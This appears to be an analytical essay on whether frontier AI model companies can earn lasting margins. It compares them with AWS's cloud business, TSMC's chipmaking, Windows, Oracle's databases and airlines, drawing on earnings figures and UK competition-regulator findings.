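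CloudPundit's *AWS 2Q14 and why the sky is not falling* (2014), a blog post by an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was more accurate about profit. The analyst expected the price of basic computing to fall almost to cost, but did not consider the cloud a commodity market. The analyst argued that customers were mainly paying for software that ran the servers and saved their own staff's time, so providers would earn their margin on more advanced services. One reader, who ran a data-centre company, disagreed. The reader compared AWS to "old school telcos" and said that anyone who expected it to become a $10 billion cash cow like Microsoft Office was "in for a long wait".

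### AWS's margin since 2014

Amazon first published AWS's results in April 2015. The table uses that release (Amazon, 2015), a later one (Amazon, 2016) and Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The figures for the second and fourth quarters of 2014 come from subtracting one twelve-month total from another.

| Quarter | AWS revenue | Operating margin before pay in shares | After pay in shares |
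|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | $1.05 billion | 23.3% | – |
| Second, 2014 | $1.01 billion | 7.7% | – |
| Fourth, 2014 | $1.42 billion | 17.0% | – |
| First, 2015 | $1.57 billion | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| Fourth, 2015 | $2.41 billion | 28.5% | – |
| First, 2016 | $2.57 billion | 27.9% | 23.5% |
| Third, 2026 | $45.98 billion | – | 38.6% |

The price war cut AWS's margin by about two thirds in a single quarter, and its revenue fell 4% even though customers were using far more computing. By the end of 2015, the margin was higher than before the price cuts.

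The cloud companies were also competing less on price. Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, told a conference in September 2016, "For the most part we're not competing on price" (Fortune, 2016). That November, another Fortune article (2016) described price cuts as levelling off while the providers' costs kept falling.

AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so CloudPundit's sceptical reader was wrong to doubt that cloud would be a cash cow, at least in accounting terms. The reader's prediction that cloud companies would always have to spend 15–25% of revenue on equipment was too low. If AWS accounts for two thirds of Amazon's capital spending this year, as it did in the third quarter, its capital spending is about 80% of its annualised revenue. Most of that spending is for growth, but Amazon's free cash flow over the past twelve months was minus $42.4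 billion.

### Why cloud customers stay

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return investors require. Each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud computing in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%.

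Cloud providers charge "egress fees" for data that customers send out of their cloud. Suppose a customer stores a million gigabytes at Google's 2014 price of 2.6 cents per gigabyte per month, or $26,000 a month, and the egress fee is 5 cents a gigabyte. Moving all the data out once costs $50,000, less than two months' storage. Keeping the data there but sending a tenth of it to a rival's servers every week costs nearly $22,000 a month. At these prices, the fees discourage customers from using two clouds at once more than they discourage them from leaving.

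The work of moving is probably a greater obstacle to leaving. Each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, and a customer's staff usually know only one set well. To switch, a company that uses its provider's databases, security tools and analysis software has to replace each one and make the replacements work together. Newcomers struggle to offer such a wide range of services, and the largest providers also have lower average costs.

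This protection may be weakening. AWS and Microsoft have told the CMA that they will drop egress fees for British customers who switch and lower them for those who use several clouds (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). The regulator also expects AI coding agents to make switching at least somewhat easier.

Model companies have much less of this protection. Customers mostly send the text a model needs with each request, so they have no large store of data to move. Amazon (2026) told investors in October that its Bedrock service sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. A company can therefore switch models without leaving AWS, and Amazon keeps the customer whichever model is ahead.

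The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, and that laboratories now sell services around their models, such as Anthropic's Managed Agents. But Anthropic's pricing is the reverse of what the Gartner analyst expected in the cloud. Anthropic charges only a few cents an hour to run an agent and earns its margin on tokens, which customers can more easily buy elsewhere.

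### Why one company makes the most advanced chips

An advanced chip factory costs $10–20 billion, according to ICLE, a research centre for law and economics. Rock's law is a rule of thumb that this cost doubles every four years, which would multiply it 32-fold in twenty years. Gordon Moore named it after Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2025).

Rising factory costs favour the chipmaker with the most sales. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and stays at the leading edge for five years, which works out to $4 billion a year. That is 10% of revenue for a manufacturer that sells $40 billion of chips a year, but half of revenue for one that sells $8 billion. The smaller company can't charge more for the same chips, so it eventually stops building the most advanced factories. Its most demanding customers then move to the larger company, which can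 more easily afford the next factory.

In 2001, 18 companies could make the most advanced chips of the day, according to figures in SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. Evans now counts only one, TSMC. 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026) puts TSMC's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 at 58.7%. TSMC still has to absorb the cost of each new generation. Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it shipped more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

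Evans replies that TSMC still captures little of the value that its chips make possible, since its 2025 profit of $53 billion was less than half of Apple's. The gap has since narrowed. TSMC earned $23.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Times of Oman's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). That was 78% of the $30.7 billion that Apple earned in almost the same three months, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). Evans could cite Nvidia instead, which relies on TSMC to make its chips and earned more than two and a half times as much as TSMC in its latest quarter.

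But a company's share of its industry's profit is different from its margin. TSMC kept 51 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, while Apple kept 27. Investors in a model company could do very well with margins like TSMC's, even if most of the value of AI went to others.

As with chips, staying at the frontier of language models keeps getting more expensive, and only a handful of companies can afford it. But a model company that falls behind can catch up faster. ICLE warns that a chip maker that misses one generation can lose customers for years, whereas Meta and xAI returned to the model leaderboards within months. Intel and Samsung can buy much the same machines as TSMC and have still spent years trying to match it, because the hard part is getting hundreds of steps to work reliably. A model company can catch up by hiring researchers who know the methods and by training its model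 on the answers of a better one.

The language model market could still end up in a similar place. The number of leading chip makers fell from 18 to one over about two decades, and frontier language models have been on sale for only a few years.

### Windows, Oracle and their free competitors

Microsoft dominated personal computing without needing a factory. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. A rival could build a better operating system and still fail because few programs would run on it.

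This power has lasted for decades and extends to other markets. In 2025 the CMA found that customers were unable or unwilling to switch away from several Microsoft products, which AWS and Google need to offer in their own clouds. Microsoft sometimes charged those two rivals more for the software than it charged customers of its own cloud.

Evans points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared the company both to Windows and to an electricity utility. The two comparisons imply opposite futures for its margins, since utilities sell a pure commodity at regulated prices. The Windows comparison holds only if models have a network effect, and they don't have an obvious one.

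User data is one possible source of lasting margins. Each search helped Google improve its results, so the search engine with the most users could improve fastest. Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that this effect is weaker for language models because most of their training data is public and changes little.

Plugins are a better candidate. If legal software companies build plugins for ChatGPT because lawyers use it, and lawyers then choose ChatGPT for those plugins, OpenAI would have something like Windows. But a plugin should be much easier to adapt for Claude than a Windows program was for the Mac. The CMA also reports that AWS and Microsoft are adopting standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds, which would make it easier to replace one agent with another.

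Oracle stayed highly profitable without a strong network effect, even though free databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL have been available since the 1990s. In Dubach's view, it won through its sales force, its support contracts and the difficulty of switching, and didn't need to have the best database. Microsoft later competed by bundling an adequate database with Windows Server at a lower price.

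A company's database holds its orders, payments and customer records, so a failed move to another database can stop the business from working. Most customers would rather pay Oracle than take that risk. Evans uses databases to illustrate a future in which the value lies in what companies build on top of models, but Oracle's history suggests that one or two model suppliers could still make large profits.

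Open-weight models now compete with closed models much as free databases competed with Oracle's, and customers still pay for the closed ones, but for a different reason. Oracle could sell much the same product for decades because its customers wanted to avoid a risky change. Model customers pay for improvements, and most switch to a better model within months. A laboratory would be in a position more like Oracle's if its agents stored a customer's instructions, permissions and past work in a form that no other company's agents could use.

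### Why airlines earn so little

Airlines show that an essential, expensive and concentrated industry can still be unprofitable. Four airlines carry most domestic passengers in the United States, and three of them, United, Delta and American, went through bankruptcy between 2002 and 2013. Airlines around the world have failed to earn their cost of capital over most of their history.

Suppose a flight costs $15,000 to operate plus $20 for each passenger, and the plane has 150 seats. The airline sells 120 tickets at $150 and makes a profit of $600. It can double that by selling the last 30 seats at $40, since an empty seat earns nothing. But if 11 of the customers who paid $150 learn to wait for the $40 fare, the profit disappears. A rival with empty seats on the same route has the same reason to cut its fares.

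New competitors can lease the same planes as established airlines and move them to whichever routes look profitable. Failing airlines often keep flying while a court reduces their debts, so their seats stay on the market, as bankrupt telecoms companies' fibre did. American airlines did better in the 2010s after a series of mergers, but they still depended heavily on income from selling frequent-flyer points to credit-card companies.

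Most model companies also buy similar equipment from one main supplier, and an idle server, like an empty airline seat, earns nothing. DeepSeek already charges half as much at off-peak hours. For now, though, the industry's servers are nearly full, and a better model can do work that other models can't, whereas a better plane flies passengers to the same places. Airlines would be a better guide to AI than the cloud is if there were a surplus of servers and the best models stopped improving.

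### Is Google better placed than an independent laboratory?

Dubach doubts that having the best model will bring lasting profit, but thinks companies that combine data centres, models and customer relationships might earn well even if models become commodities. Google is the fullest example, since it also designs its own chips and can put its Gemini models into its search engine and office software.

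Owning more layers can make computing cheaper. Suppose an independent laboratory pays $100 to rent servers from a cloud company with Google Cloud's 36% margin, so the servers cost the cloud company $64. If half of that pays for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia keeps 67% of its revenue as operating profit, about $21 of the $64 is Nvidia's profit. A company that owned the data centres and could make equally good chips at Nvidia's cost would pay about $43.

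That is the most Google could save, and in a shortage the real saving is smaller, because when Google runs Gemini on a server it gives up the $100 that a customer such as Anthropic would have paid to use it. Google also earns money from Claude's success, because Anthropic rents computing from Google.

In a price war, Google could sell Gemini at cost for years, while an independent laboratory would have to keep raising money from investors. Alphabet's third-quarter profit was more than two and a half times Anthropic's whole computing bill.

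Investors also have limited patience with Alphabet. Its shares fell sharply in October after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

Owning every layer has not put Google ahead in the market for models. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, yet it has usually led in revenue on OpenRouter. Its independence may even help it reach customers. Amazon's list of recent additions to Bedrock included several models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Google.

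Google's success would also be weak evidence that models are profitable, because Google Cloud's results combine Gemini with ordinary cloud services and chip sales, and the search engine had billions of users long before Gemini. Amazon is a clearer case because its Ergo model does noticeably worse than Claude on Amazon's own coding test, yet AWS is one of the most profitable businesses in AI. Amazon also recorded a gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on its investments in Anthropic. A company with data centres and loyal customers can therefore prosper without a leading model of its own, but this doesn't help a laboratory that mainly sells models.

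### High costs don't guarantee high margins

| Business | Does it need a lot of capital? | Could customers get the same thing elsewhere? | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Yes | Not the most advanced chips | Operating margin of 58.7% |
| AWS | Yes | Yes, after a slow and risky move | Operating margin of 38.6% |
| Windows | No | No, many programs ran only on Windows | High |
| Oracle's databases | No | Yes, even for free, after a risky move | High |
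| Airlines | Yes | Yes, often on the same day | Poor |

Three of these businesses need enormous amounts of capital, and their results range from excellent to poor. Mobile operators, which also spend heavily on equipment their rivals can match, have done better than airlines but much worse than TSMC. Profitability is much more closely related to the alternatives customers have than to the cost of the equipment.

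The alternatives customers have are therefore a better guide to a frontier model maker's future margin than the billions it spends on training. Those alternatives vary with the work. A programmer with a routine task can already choose among many models, but a company with a problem that only the best model can solve has no alternative until a rival catches up.
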